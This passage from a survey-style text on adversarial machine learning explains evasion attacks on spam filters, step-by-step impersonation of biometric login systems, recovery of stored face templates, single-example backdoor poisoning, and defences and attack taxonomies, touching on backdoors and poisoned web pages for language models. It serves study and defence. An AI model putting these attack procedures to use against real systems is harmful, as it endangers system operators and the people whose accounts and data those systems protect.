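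The attacker needs to change only one feature because changing any other would lower the score less for the same cost. Suppose the ideal advertisement's score exceeds the threshold by 8. One feature has weight 1 and costs 1 per unit to change, and another has weight 4 and costs 2 per unit. Lowering the score to the threshold costs 8 with the first feature and 4 with the second, and any mixture falls in between. The method can get as close to the lowest cost as the attacker likes, and greater precision takes only a few more queries per feature.

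Yes-or-no features, such as whether an email contains a certain word, are harder for the attacker because they can't be changed by a small amount. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can affect the label is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. If all changes to the advertisement matter equally to the attacker, they can still find a message that is labeled "legitimate" and has at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts with the legitimate email, which differs from the advertisement in many words, and treats each difference as a change. They then try to undo single changes, or to replace two changes with one, while keeping the label "legitimate". As long as some message with that label has fewer than half as many changes, one of its changes can replace two of the current ones, so the attacker can continue.

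Some classifiers resist this kind of search. Lowd and Meek give the example of a classifier that accepts exactly two inputs and would therefore be useless for email. An attacker who starts with one input can find the other only by a lucky guess or by trying an exponential number of combinations.

For a realistic test, Lowd and Meek trained two kinds of linear spam filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages. A simulated attacker sent emails to a test account to see which ones the filter blocked. Lowd and Meek ran this attack 1,000 times for each filter and word list.

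| Words the attacker could change | Type of filter | Median queries | Median words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 261,000 | 23 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 119,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 25,000 | 34 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 10,000 | 12 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 23,000 | 31 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 9,000 | 12 |

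The cost was within 17% of the minimum in more than half of these runs, and never more than 50% above it. These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a first word that flipped the label. Even the lowest median, 9,000 test emails to disguise one advertisement, is a lot for one account. But Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, and they say an attacker who knows something about spam can succeed with far fewer queries.

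Later work showed that the attacker doesn't need to reconstruct the boundary. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the result to any classifier for which one of the two regions is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in the region never leaves it, as with the spherical detector from the poisoning calculations. The attacker searches directly for an input that gets through and differs little from the attack they want to send. According to Huang and colleagues, one version of this search uses fewer queries against linear classifiers than the original method.

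Huang and colleagues also explain why the theory is an imperfect guide to real attacks. As with poisoning, a real input with exactly the right features may not exist. With hundreds of thousands of features, even a polynomial number of queries may be too many. However, a spammer doesn't need the best possible disguise and can stop at the first one that is good enough.

### Impersonating another user

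A login system gives an attacker less to start with. The attacker has no example of an input that the system accepts as the victim, because the victim's measurements are secret. Garcia and colleagues get around this by starting from the attacker's own data. Their attacker is a registered user who knows some other people's usernames, and proceeds as follows:

1. Submit unaltered samples of the attacker's own face or device, and keep the accepted ones as "yes" examples.
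2. Distort the samples more and more until the system refuses them, and keep those as "no" examples. If the distortion is too weak, the system still accepts the sample, and if it is too strong, the sample resembles nobody and teaches the attacker little.
3. Train a substitute model to predict the system's answers from these examples.
4. Take one of the original samples and use LIME, a method for explaining a model's decisions, to find which features count most towards a "no".
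5. Give those features new random values from the ranges that LIME associates with a "no", then submit the result under a randomly chosen username. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the system accepts.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records how the model classifies them, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's weights rank the input's features by their influence on the classification. LIME was designed to help people understand opaque models, but an attacker can use the same ranking to choose what to change. The attacker runs LIME on the substitute model, so it uses no queries to the real system.

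A "no" in this procedure seems to mean that the system has stopped recognising the attacker. The attacker finds the boundary around their own identity, crosses it, and hopes to land in someone else's region, so the attacker can't choose the victim. Garcia and colleagues also tested a shorter version, QuickStart, which leaves out the substitute model and LIME.

### How well the impersonation worked

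The first target was the system that recognises computers by their USB timing. The researchers had data from nine identical machines and removed the two that caused false positives. Each of the remaining seven took a turn as the attacker's machine, and the attacker knew all seven usernames. With QuickStart, five of the seven attackers (71%) passed as another machine, after an average of about 112 queries, compared with four (57%) after about 133 queries with LIME. A difference of one machine is very weak evidence about whether LIME helps.

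Garcia and colleagues claim in their abstract that the attack succeeds on this system in under 100 queries, but neither version did. Only a simpler replay attack, in which the attacker sends one of their own samples over and over, met that limit, with an average of 57 queries. Its success rate is 71% in the results table but 100% in the text. Garcia and colleagues put little weight on this attack because a system could easily reject samples that never vary.

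The system accepted one forgery even though its timings did not closely match the victim's, with too many near zero and two milliseconds. An attacker doesn't have to reproduce a victim's fingerprint if the model wrongly accepts some other pattern.

The second target was face recognition, with 15 photographs each of 50 people. The attacker knew 15 of the usernames. Three types of classifier used measurements from FaceNet. The attacker either changed random pixels in a photograph or used a neural network to compress the face into a short list of numbers, changed those numbers, and turned them back into a natural-looking face.

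Garcia and colleagues also tried two defences that add examples to the training data. The first adds a class of images made of random pixels, so that the model can recognise such images as belonging to nobody. The second also adds a class of artificial faces. Each cell in the table gives the share of attackers who succeeded with QuickStart, then with LIME.

| Classifier | Alteration | No defence | Random images added | Random images and fake faces added |
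|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Pixels | 40% / 80% | 7% / 27% | 0% / 7% |
| Support vector machine | Generated faces | 87% / 87% | 87% / 87% | 33% / 20% |
| Random forest | Pixels | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 93% / 93% |
| Random forest | Generated faces | 87% / 93% | 80% / 80% | 93% / 93% |
| Neural network | Pixels | 60% / 87% | 67% / 73% | 27% / 60% |
| Neural network | Generated faces | 87% / 87% | 87% / 87% | 53% / 93% |

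Together, the two defences protected the support vector machine fairly well but hardly protected the random forest. The test favoured the defences because the defender made the fake faces with the attacker's own generator. Garcia and colleagues expect that attackers could modify their inputs to get around this training.

Every percentage in the table is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests that each test had 15 attackers. If so, a seven-point difference represents one attacker. This probably explains the odd result in the last row, where LIME did slightly better against the fully defended neural network than against the undefended one.

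Random inputs also worked surprisingly well against the undefended models, letting in 60% to 93% of attackers. Against the neural network, they needed only 11 to 13 queries, about a tenth as many as the full attack. But the models classified most of these inputs as the same one or few victims. An attacker who didn't know the right username would fail, and the operator could stop most of the attacks by protecting those accounts. The full attack succeeded against more victims, which is a better reason to use it than its success rate. The first defence stopped random inputs completely.

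Finally, the researchers registered the same 50 people with Face++, a commercial face recognition service. Random inputs failed. QuickStart succeeded for 53% of attackers (probably eight) after about 164 queries, and the version with LIME succeeded for 60% (probably nine) after about 155. This is the most convincing of the face experiments because the generator used against the FaceNet models was itself derived from FaceNet, which Garcia and colleagues concede partly breaks the assumption that the attacker knows nothing about the model. A real login page might still lock an attacker out long before the hundredth attempt.

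### Recovering a stored face from yes-or-no answers

A much stronger attack is possible when the attacker can send thousands of queries. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026) shows how to recover the victim's stored measurements using only the system's acceptances and refusals. The attack works even if the system keeps those measurements encrypted at all times.

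The stored template f is a list of 512 numbers, and in one common design the system accepts any measurement within a distance r of it. The accepted measurements therefore fill a sphere centred on the template. The attacker first submits other people's measurements under the victim's name until the system wrongly accepts one. From there the attacker picks a random direction, moves far enough to be outside the sphere, and repeatedly halves the gap between the accepted and rejected points, as in the threshold example. After twenty answers, the attacker has a point almost exactly on the sphere's surface.

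On a flat page, three points on a circle determine its centre. In 512 dimensions, the attacker needs 513 points. Each surface point $q_i$ satisfies $\|f - q_i\|^2 = r^2$, and subtracting the equation for one point from the equation for another leaves

$$2f \cdot (q_j - q_i) = \|q_j\|^2 - \|q_i\|^2$$

The squared terms in f cancel, leaving 512 linear equations that the attacker can solve for the template. If the system wrongly accepts one stranger in a thousand, the attack takes about 1,000 queries to find the first accepted measurement and 20 × 513 = 10,260 to find the surface points.

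Rahimi and colleagues tested two face recognition networks on 300 victims from each of two photograph collections. Depending on the setting, they recovered between 97.6% and 100% of the templates with an error below 1% of the acceptance threshold. Using a face-generating model to rule out templates that no real face would produce reduced the number of queries to about 2,000. If the system also reveals how similar each measurement is to the template, about 50 queries are enough. Hiding the similarity scores therefore multiplies the number of queries an attacker needs by 40 to 200, but does not prevent the attack.

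This attacker can choose the victim, unlike the one in Garcia and colleagues' experiments, but needs much deeper access. The attacker must know the network that measures faces and submit lists of numbers directly to the matching system, for instance by controlling the sensor. Someone holding photographs up to a phone can't do that. The experiments also had no query limit and no detector for such searches.

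A recovered template can help an attacker get past other systems. In an earlier paper, *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026), the same researchers turned templates recovered from similarity scores back into face images. The images got past the same system at least 99% of the time, and past a system based on a different network 50% to 85% of the time.

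### Limiting what queries reveal

The simplest defence is to allow fewer queries. NIST, the US standards agency, requires login systems to limit failed authentication attempts. A limit of ten failures per account would block a search that needs thousands of queries. It would work less well against Garcia and colleagues' attacker, who collects many of the refusals on their own account and spreads the later attempts over 15 others. A strict limit also lets anyone who knows a username deny service to its owner by failing on purpose until the account locks.

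Another defence is to make each answer less useful. For spam filters, Barreno and colleagues mention suppressing bounce messages and blocking images that load from the sender's server, because a spammer can use either to learn whether a message arrived. They add that a defender can never remove all feedback, but might sometimes send false feedback.

They also consider randomizing some of the classifier's answers, and expect this to help in only a few cases. The threshold example shows why. Suppose the gate gives the wrong answer at random one time in five. An attacker who repeats each query 15 times and takes the majority answer still has about a 96% chance of finding the threshold, using 150 queries instead of ten. The gate also turns away a fifth of its legitimate visitors. A defender could randomize answers only near the boundary, which would affect fewer legitimate visitors, but the attacker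 could repeat queries there too.

A defender can also look for the search itself. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed a system that remembers past queries and recognises a search because its successive queries tend to lie close together. The first such detector examined each account separately, so an attacker with several accounts could avoid it. *Blacklight* (2020) introduced a detector that compares each new image with earlier ones from all users. It relies on the fact that an attacker who wants a nearly unchanged image to fool the classifier has to keep sending variations of it.

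Harmless images can be similar too, such as successive frames from a security camera. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore adds a second test. When a group of images looks suspiciously similar, the detector checks whether the classifier's confidence follows a pattern over time. Confidence usually follows a pattern during a search because the attacker chooses each image in response to the classifier's last answer.

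The test mixed attack queries with thousands of ordinary images and camera frames. On the larger of two image collections, Blacklight with its recommended settings caught an average of 91% of attack queries, with a false positive rate of 42%. The new detector caught nearly all of them, with a false positive rate of 6%. It identified attacks within about 45 queries on that collection and about 20 on the other. A 6% false positive rate would still burden a busy service, though the test contained unusually many similar harmless images.

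*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports that Blacklight caught nearly every rival attack that relied on labels alone, but not a randomised version of the paper's own attack. These detectors were also built for image classifiers and may work poorly for face login. Detection after forty-five queries would be early enough to interrupt the attacks on face recognition described above, but each honest user also sends a login system very similar pictures day after day, and the detectors might flag those too.

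### Comparing the two kinds of attack

| | Finding the boundary at test time | Poisoning at training time |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Sending inputs and seeing at least some answers | Getting data into the training set |
| What changes | The attacker's knowledge | The model |
| Who is affected | The user or system that the attacker then targets | Anyone whose inputs the changed model treats differently |
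| How long the effect lasts | Until the boundary moves enough to make the knowledge useless | Until the operator removes the data and retrains, restores a clean model, or newer data outweigh the poison |
| Traces left | Queries in the logs, often many similar ones | Planted examples in the training data, and altered behaviour in the model |
| Main defences | Query limits, less feedback, detection of searches | Data checks such as RONI, limits on each contributor, learning methods that resist outliers |

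Template attacks are an exception to the entry on duration. An operator can retrain a model or replace a password, but the victim of a template attack can't get a new face. If the operator switches to another recognition network, the old template stops working, but a face image made from that template may still work.

The two kinds of attack also need different defences, so an operator who has defended against one may still be fully exposed to the other. RONI tests only new training examples, so it can't detect an attacker who only queries the model. A query limit does little against someone who poisons a language model through public web pages and never queries it.

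### When a query is also training data

An attacker can use boundary finding to prepare for poisoning. The calculations for poisoning a spherical detector assumed that the attacker already knew its centre. If the attacker can see whether the detector accepts each input, they could in principle find the centre with the method of Rahimi and colleagues and then start poisoning.

Searching for a boundary can also poison a system that learns from the queries it receives. Suppose the gate in the threshold example raises its threshold by 0.1 whenever it admits someone whose score is within 1 of it, much as some face recognition systems update a template after a successful match. An attacker who runs the same search by halving now concludes that the threshold is between 37.40 and 37.50. But the last four attempts each triggered an update, so the attacker has accidentally poisoned the gate, raising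 its threshold from 37.25 to 37.65, which is outside that range.

In Barreno's terms, the same search by an attacker is exploratory if the gate stays fixed and causative if the operator lets the gate learn from accepted attempts.

Lowd and Meek ended their paper by asking whether knowing how to defeat a spam filter today would be any use tomorrow if the filter retrains often. Huang and colleagues answer that retraining can counter an attacker's attempts to learn about a detector, but that an attacker can also exploit it to amplify a weak attack over many rounds.

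Even training on captured attacks carries a risk of poisoning. Garcia and colleagues made their own fake faces for the second defence, so no attacker could influence them. An operer who instead collected refused login attempts and labelled them as fakes would let attackers supply the examples. An attacker could then submit slightly distorted pictures of a real user until the system learned to refuse that user, the same trick that made a spam filter block ordinary mail.

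## How much does the attacker need to know?

An attacker who knows little about a classifier can often still attack it by guessing, by practising on a substitute model, or by using tricks that work on many systems. How much the missing knowledge weakens the attack depends on what the attacker doesn't know. In one set of experiments, attackers could poison an image classifier about as well without knowing its exact architecture, but attackers who knew only a fifth of a malware detector's features almost always failed.

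### Five components of knowledge

Biggio and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into five components. The table applies them to SpamBayes, the open-source spam filter from the dictionary attack.

| Component | In SpamBayes | Can an outsider know it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The emails the filter has learned from | Only those the outsider sent |
| Features | The words and other tokens in an email | Yes, from the published code |
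| Learning algorithm | The formulas for scoring words and messages | Yes, from the published code |
| Trained parameters | The current score of each word | Only by estimating them from similar mail |
| Feedback | Whether a test email reaches the inbox | Sometimes, for example if the recipient replies |

Most papers use three broader labels, which *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018) defines in terms of the first four components. A *white-box* attacker knows all four. A *grey-box* attacker typically knows the features and the type of algorithm, but has to collect similar data to estimate the parameters. A *black-box* attacker has no detailed knowledge of any of the four, but can send inputs and see the outputs.

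Biggio and Roli add that even a black-box attacker always knows something about the system. For example, some malware detectors run a program and record what it does. Adding code that never runs won't change such a detector's output, so the attacker has to know at least whether the detector runs programs or only analyzes their code.

In a poisoning attack, even a white-box attacker can't know the final parameters, because the training that produces them happens after the attack. The attacker has to predict them from the other components.

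### What the labels hide

Two grey-box attackers can know quite different things. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), the attacker has "limited knowledge", Biggio and Roli's other name for grey-box. This attacker knows the training data, the features, the model and the quantity that training minimises, and is unaware only of the victim's defence. The grey-box attacker in *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) knows the subject area and the task, but can only approximate the type of model.

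Suppose two attackers want to poison a bank's fraud detector. One knows the training data and the type of model, and can train a copy of the undefended detector and test every poisoned record on it. The other knows neither, and has to find similar records elsewhere, choose a plausible type of model, and hope that poisoned records that work on this substitute also work on the bank's detector.

"Black-box" is just as ambiguous. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026), the black-box attacker's practice model differs from the victim's in only one respect, which can be the architecture, the training settings or the training data. So an attacker who knows the victim's architecture and training settings and has part of its training data counts as black-box, despite knowing far more than the grey-box attacker in *The Eminence in Shadow*.

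### Guessing the words of one email

The focused attack on SpamBayes aims to block one email by sending spam that contains words likely to appear in it. Barreno and colleagues tested how much knowing those words helps the attacker. They varied the share of the target's words that the attacker guessed correctly and averaged the results over 35 attacks. The attack emails made up 1% of inboxes of about 1,000 messages.

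| Words guessed | Target classified as legitimate | As unsure | As spam | As legitimate, with RONI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% | 21% |

An attacker who guesses half of the words in an email almost always keeps the filter from recognising it as legitimate, although the filter usually marks it "unsure". The attack works despite wrong guesses because the spam scores of the guessed words rise a lot, while those of the other words fall only slightly.

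Someone who knows nothing about the email could send the Usenet word list instead. At the same level of contamination, that list kept the filter from recognising 53% of all legitimate mail. The list is therefore more effective than guessing 10% of the words but less effective than guessing 30%, though this comparison is rough because the guessing figures are for chosen targets and the list's figure is for ordinary mail.

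Attacks that use knowledge of the target email are also harder to detect. RONI, which tests each training email's effect on a set of quiz emails, caught every dictionary attack email. It caught only 7% of the focused attack emails when the attacker guessed 10% of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker guessed all of them. RONI can miss focused attacks because the quiz emails may be nothing like the target. It detects more of them when the attacker guesses more words correctly, because the attack emails then share more words with the quiz emails. Even when the attacker guessed every word, about four in five targets failed to arrive as legitimate.

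The experiment probably overstates how much guessing a given share of a message's words would help an attacker in practice. It made every word equally easy to guess, whereas a real attacker would mostly guess common words. Those words also appear in other people's mail, so they tend to be weaker evidence of whether a message is spam.

### Why defenders assume a well-informed attacker

Like other security researchers, Barreno and colleagues follow a habit of overestimating the attacker that is much older than machine learning. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not have to be secret and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key.

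Designers have reason to assume that an attacker knows how their system works, because defenders rarely find out what an attacker has learned and a leaked design is harder to replace than a leaked key. Biggio and colleagues likewise reject "security by obscurity", which relies on hiding how a system works, and advise designers to assume that they can keep very little fully secret.

The principle doesn't apply perfectly to classifiers, because most of them have no key. The closest equivalents are the training data and the parameters, but nobody designed them to be secret, and an attacker may be able to approximate both.

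Critics object that this assumption exaggerates the practical risk. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this case for network intrusion detectors. Many published attacks use the model's gradient, which shows how a small change in each feature would change the output. Calculating the gradient requires the model's parameters, which a real attacker doesn't have. Outsiders also aren't supposed to be able to query these detectors. Defences against these attacks can therefore require a lot of resources while adding little protection.

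### Practising on a substitute

An attacker without the parameters can train a substitute model, use its gradient to design inputs, and try them on the real system. Garcia and colleagues' attacker did something similar with login systems. The method works when an attack *transfers*, meaning that an input designed to fool one model also fools another. The 2020 survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* reports that attacks can transfer even between models with different training data.

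Attacks meant to produce a particular wrong answer rarely transfer, but the survey points out that this doesn't matter when a classifier has only two classes. If a malware detector misclassifies a malicious program, it can only label it "legitimate", which is what the attacker wants.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) found two main factors that affect how well attacks transfer from a substitute model to the target, for both poisoning and test-time attacks. They are the target model's own vulnerability, which is the only one a defender controls, and the complexity of the substitute.

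Transfer is also unreliable in individual cases. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) argues that an attacker who doesn't know the target's parameters can't predict whether a particular input will fool it. Even an 80% chance of success would be too low for someone trying to get past face recognition at an airport, but a spammer who sends a million emails could accept a much lower rate. This uncertainty therefore protects mainly against attackers who need a particular attempt to succeed.

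### Which missing knowledge matters most?

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) measured how each kind of missing knowledge affects poisoning. Its FAIL model describes attackers by their knowledge of the features, the algorithm and the training examples (called instances), and by their *leverage*, meaning the features they can change.

The main test used Drebin, a detector for malicious Android apps with 545,333 features. The attacker has a malicious app and wants Drebin to accept it. The attacker takes harmless apps, adds about ten of the malicious app's features to each, and gets them into the training data. The apps remain harmless, so whoever labels them will usually label them correctly. The attacker tests the poison on a substitute model first and goes ahead only if it works there.

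Suciu and colleagues ran 1,717 attacks at each level of knowledge, with at most 425 poisoned apps per attack, or 0.5% of the training set.

| What the attacker knows | Success on the substitute | Success on the real detector |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 50% | 50% |
| Everything except the algorithm's settings | 38% | 35% |
| Everything except the exact algorithm | 42% | 33% |
| Only a tenth of the training data | 69% | 27% |
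| None of the training data, but has a similar set a tenth as large | 53% | 21% |
| Only 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Only 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |

Hiding the algorithm reduced the success rate by about a third, while hiding 40% of the features reduced it by about three-quarters. Attackers who knew few features also greatly overestimated their success. Their substitute models were easy to fool, so they expected to succeed 79% of the time but succeeded 3% of the time. A defender could therefore use some features that outsiders can't observe, such as a program's reputation among the company's customers. This relies on obscurity, so it stops working if the features leak.

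The results were very different for a neural network that recognises objects in photographs, where secrecy would have given almost no protection. Poisoning succeeded 70% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge, and between 62% and 71% of the time with any of the gaps in knowledge that Suciu and colleagues tested.

Missing knowledge mattered much more in a test-time attack on a classifier of handwritten digits. The attack succeeded 80% of the time with full knowledge, but only 3% to 20% of the time when the attacker's knowledge was incomplete in any one area. It tried to produce a particular wrong digit, and such errors rarely transfer between models. These results cover only three classifiers and two attack methods, so they don't show that poisoning generally requires less knowledge than evasion.

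### One poisoned example, without seeing the data

A more recent result concerns an attacker who has seen none of the training data. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that such an attacker can plant a backdoor with a single example. Earlier proofs for one example required the attacker to know either the whole training set or its exact distribution. For a linear classifier, the attack has three steps:

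1. Choose a random direction in the space of features. If there are many features, this direction is almost at right angles to every genuine example, so the genuine data have little influence on what the classifier learns about it.
2. Place one training example far out in that direction, labelled with the class the attacker wants.
3. After training, add a multiple of that example to any input that the classifier should put in that class.

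The distance r of the poisoned example from the origin has to satisfy

$$r > \frac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \frac{4}{C}}\right)$$

Here n is the number of training examples, R is the greatest distance of any genuine example from the origin, and C is the weight that training gives to errors. τ is an upper bound on how closely any genuine example lines up with the chosen direction, and is 0 if every genuine example is at right angles to it.

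At this distance, training gives the poisoned example a score of at least 1. If no genuine input scores below −B, adding B times the poisoned example to any genuine input raises its score to at least 0, which puts it in the attacker's class.

The formula also shows that the poison might be conspicuous. With 1,000 training examples, 10,000 features and R and C both equal to 1, a τ of 0.05 is enough with a probability above 99.9%. The poisoned example then has to be about 50 times as far out as any genuine one. A simple outlier check, such as the spherical detector from the poisoning calculations, would discard it.

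Much shorter distances were enough in experiments on standard data sets, where the attack succeeded every time. But Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether it could escape detection. The result shows that keeping the data secret is not enough protection, though their attacker still needs to know the learning algorithm, its settings and the size of the training set.

### What real attackers do

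*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers outside research usually rely on simple tricks. The researchers examined web pages analysed by a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a real company's pages to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about half of these until they had found 100 that looked like deliberate attempts to evade detection.

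The most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). None of these requires any knowledge of the detector's parameters. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that attackers used gradients, since only the attacker knows how a page was made. Their sample also leaves out any page that the detector confidently accepted, and the most successful attacks would be among those pages.

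They also analysed a 2021 competition in which contestants had to alter ten phishing pages, without changing how they looked, so that seven detectors would accept them. Contestants couldn't see inside the detectors, which returned only a probability of phishing. Four teams still got every page past every detector, using between 320 and 9,982 queries. The winning team used the fewest queries but took 42 days, while one person working alone finished in 12 days with 608 queries. Contestants made up for knowing nothing about the models by using the detectors' feedback and their expertise in building web pages.

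Real systems often give less feedback than that. On Facebook, a spammer has to get past separate checks for automated activity, fake accounts, suspicious behaviour and forbidden content. A spammer whose post is blocked usually can't tell which check blocked it, so they don't know what to change.

### What outsiders can reach

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI about what outsiders could access in their systems. About 72% said outsiders had no access to the training data, and about 76% said the same of the model. Only 4.1% described a system that met the conditions for a white-box evasion attack, compared with 34.6% for a black-box one.

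The number of queries allowed also differed from what researchers tend to assume. About 37% of respondents allowed none, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that most of the black-box evasion papers in the comparison required.

These answers describe the access that companies intend to give, so they leave out leaks and break-ins. Even among respondents whose training data was closed to outsiders, at least 42% took some of it from public sources, where an attacker could have poisoned it beforehand.

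*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that attacks on machine-learning systems are much more frequent than many practitioners realise. It also reports that practitioners worry most about poisoning and stolen models, while most research on attacks is about evasion.

### When full knowledge is a download away

White-box attacks are realistic when a company publishes the model it uses. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studies Magika, a model that helps Gmail identify the type of each attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. If Magika mistakes a malicious document for another type of file, the document goes to a scanner that isn't designed to catch it.

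Google had released Magika with its parameters, and a few test emails suggested that Gmail was using the same version. The researchers could therefore calculate gradients on their own computers. Changing 13 bytes of a file made Magika misclassify it in 90% of cases. The researchers also worked with Gmail's staff to produce malware that got past the entire system.

Nasr and colleagues accept that criminals rarely use gradients, because there is usually an easier way. They argue that gradients were easier in this case, since disguising malware from a specialised scanner takes a lot of work. Their experiment shows that the attack was possible, but gives no evidence that criminals had used it.

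They then built a defended version that depends on a small set of secrets, much as a cipher depends on its key. Even a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. Google has since deployed this version in Gmail.

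## Where does the classification fail, and what have later ones changed?

Barreno's classification suits a filter that sorts inputs into two classes and an attacker who manipulates either its training data or its inputs. It fits less well when an attack needs both, or when the system writes text. Later schemes solve some of these problems but bring back an old confusion about availability, and none of the main ones records how long an attack takes.

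### Are the axes independent?

Barreno and colleagues treat their three axes as independent, but they found few published exploratory attacks on availability. Their example of such an attack, the flood of unwanted replies, barely has a targeted version.

The shortage probably arises because an unchanged classifier gives a legitimate input the same answer whether or not the attacker sends anything. To deny service, the attacker needs some other connection to legitimate users, such as a shared processor, the radio channel that carries their signals, or a rule that blocks an address after a suspicious message. A poisoner doesn't need such a connection, because everyone's inputs go through the changed model.

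Later research has found targeted versions, such as "blocker documents" that keep a language model from answering one chosen question. These are hard to classify for a different reason. The attack is exploratory because it doesn't change the model, but the document stays in the collection and affects everyone who asks the question, much as poisoned training data would.

### Backdoors need both kinds of influence

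A backdoor's trigger must appear both in the training data and in an input at test time. Barreno's causative game allows this, since the attacker chooses a procedure for each stage. But the label "causative" doesn't distinguish backdoors from the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, which does its damage when ordinary mail from other people arrives. A defender can search incoming inputs for a backdoor's trigger, but this won't help against a dictionary attack, which doesn't use one.

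Specificity is awkward too. A backdoor works on any input that contains the trigger, which sounds indiscriminate, yet it leaves all other inputs alone.

Biggio and Roli call an attacker causative if they can manipulate both training and test data, and exploratory if they can manipulate only test data. Backdoors fit the first definition well. Taken literally, though, neither definition covers someone who posts poisoned web pages and never sends the model an input.

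The US standards agency NIST published its own classification, *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. The face-poisoning attack with patterned glasses arguably requires both too, since the attacker alters a face at test time and the system then learns from the altered measurements. As Vassilev and colleagues note, an attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing the training program's source code, so not every backdoor requires poisoned data.

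MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attack techniques from a US non-profit research organisation, splits the backdoor into two entries, "Poison AI Model" for planting it and "Insert Backdoor Trigger" for using it. MITRE lists the second entry only for predictive systems, so it doesn't cover a trigger phrase in a chatbot's input.

### Systems that write text

False positives and false negatives exist only where each input has a correct class. A request for a poem has no single correct answer, so the cost function in Barreno's game has nothing to compare the output with. A poisoned programming assistant that writes insecure code produces neither a false positive nor a false negative.

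One solution is to define violations by what the attacker achieves. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of attacks and defences, defines integrity attacks as those that produce outputs the attacker chooses, and availability attacks as those that prevent access to meaningful outputs or to the system's features. Under these definitions, the insecure code violates integrity, and a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish violates availability.

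But the two definitions can overlap. For example, a company might plant text that makes a shopping assistant refuse to discuss a competitor's products. The refusal is the output the company chose, and it also denies customers a meaningful answer.

### Adding the pipeline and the kind of error

Papernot and colleagues kept the word "exploratory" for attacks on a finished model but organised their survey around the whole system. At test time, the system collects data from sensors or files, converts them into features, runs the model and acts on the output. An attacker can interfere at any of these stages. This helps with Barreno's example of intrusions sent under a forged address, because the fault there is in the last stage, when the system decides whom to block.

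They also replaced privacy with confidentiality, which covers the model itself as well as its training data. They included attackers who can read the training data and use it to imitate the model, whereas Barreno's influence axis concerns only attackers who can change that data. Their organising scheme leaves out specificity.

*Wild Patterns*, the 2018 survey by Biggio and Roli, stayed closer to Barreno's classification. It kept influence, violation and specificity within Biggio's model of the attacker, and added *error specificity*. An error is specific if the attacker wants one particular wrong class, and generic if any wrong class will do. With only two classes, each input can be misclassified in only one way, so specific and generic errors are the same.

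Barreno's specificity axis separates attacks by how many inputs they target, but it cannot record which wrong answer the attacker needs. This matters for a car that recognises many road signs. Making every stop sign look like a speed limit sign is an indiscriminate attack with a specific error. Making the car misread one stop sign at one junction as anything else is a targeted attack with a generic error.

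### What NIST changed

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Classifying attacks by type of system is new. They treat predictive systems, such as classifiers, separately from generative ones, such as chatbots.

For predictive systems, a list of six capabilities replaces the choice between causative and exploratory attacks. An attacker may control the training data, the test inputs, the model's parameters or the source code, or may only be able to send queries. The sixth item, "label limit", is a restriction under which a poisoner cannot choose the labels of the poisoned examples. It is still useful because it separates attacks that need wrong labels from those, like the dictionary attack, that work with correct ones.

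Specificity is no longer a separate dimension in the NIST report. Availability poisoning there typically degrades a model on all inputs, whereas targeted poisoning violates integrity on a few. The focused attack on SpamBayes, which blocks one chosen email, has no obvious place in this scheme. Its narrow target suggests an integrity violation, but the harm is to availability, because a legitimate user loses a message. Barreno's table has a cell for this attack because it treats specificity separately.

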